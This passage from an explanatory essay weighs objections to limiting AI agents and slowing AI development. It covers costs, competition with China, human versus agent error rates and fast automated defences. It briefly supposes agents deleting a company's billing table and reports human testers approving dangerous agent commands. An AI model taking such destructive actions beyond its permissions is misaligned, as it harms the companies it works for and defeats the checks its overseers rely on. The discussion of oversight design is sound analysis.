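The simplest objection to limits is that they reduce the amount of useful work done. Suppose each agent does work worth $200 a day. Cutting the fleet from 50 agents to 14 would cost $7,200 a day, or $1.8 million over 250 working days. Keeping all 50 but barring them from live databases might lose 5% of their work, or $125,000 a year. The smaller fleet would have to prevent far more harm to justify its cost, so the objection is much stronger against limits on the number of agents than against limits on dangerous permissions.

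Slowing the whole field could do much more harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people will die because of a delay. His case for pacing holds only if the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths. OpenAI's pauses were too short to show how much harm a year's delay would do.

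### Rivals that don't slow down

Competition gives companies a reason to ignore limits, and governments may have the same reason. Amodei had earlier called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. When he changed his mind in September, President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That suspicion is understandable, because the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

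People who favour limits disagree about how much this matters. Amodei wants to use the time that America's lead allows. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, so China would have to take part. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers the lead larger than Amodei does and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection to a pause is about rivals.

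OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for others to stop, which counts against the claim that competition makes every limit impossible. But a company that accepts an 11-day delay may not accept a year-long one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days its own chief executive recommends, as we would expect if competition discourages long delays.

The objection is weaker for a company that limits its own agents. If a competitor's agents delete that competitor's billing table, the engineer's company isn't harmed. The engineer's company needs everyone else to observe the limit only if their failures could also harm it, or if careful companies would lose business to careless ones.

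### People make mistakes too

Limits on machines may leave more decisions to people, who get tired and treat similar cases differently. Mitchell and colleagues agree that an agent could be fairer in some jobs because it has no hunger or moods. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which is another reason not to assume that human control is safer.

The comparison should include the size of the worst failure as well as the average error rate. Suppose a team of clerks gets 3% of 10,000 daily refunds wrong, or 300 a day. An agent normally gets 1% wrong, but on one day in 50 it applies a bad rule to every refund:

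0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 298 errors a day on average

The agent makes fewer errors than the clerks on 49 days out of 50, but its overall average is no better. If the company lets it issue only 1,000 refunds before someone checks a sample, the bad day produces 1,000 errors and the average falls to 118 a day. The person checking doesn't need to be especially reliable, because on the bad day every refund in the sample will be wrong. So a limit can make an agent safer than people without handing its work back to them.

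Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged income figures and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. A single official who misunderstood the rules could have harmed only the people whose cases she handled.

### Defences at machine speed

If an attacker's agents steal data within seconds, an engineer who insists on approving every defensive step will be too slow to stop them. This is a sound objection to a general limit on speed, but a defence can be fast without being very autonomous. A car's automatic emergency brake, for example, reacts quickly but can only brake. Similarly, a program might immediately suspend an account that appears stolen and leave a person to restore it if the alarm was false.

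An agent that has to improvise against a new kind of attack needs more freedom. It can do some of the work before an attack, as in OpenAI's September pause, when agents searched for weaknesses and the company repaired them before training resumed. For the work during an attack, people can decide in advance which machines the agent may disconnect and for how long, with someone on duty to take over. They also need to limit how much it may disconnect, because an overactive defence can take healthy machines out of service, as AWS's health checks did in 2025.
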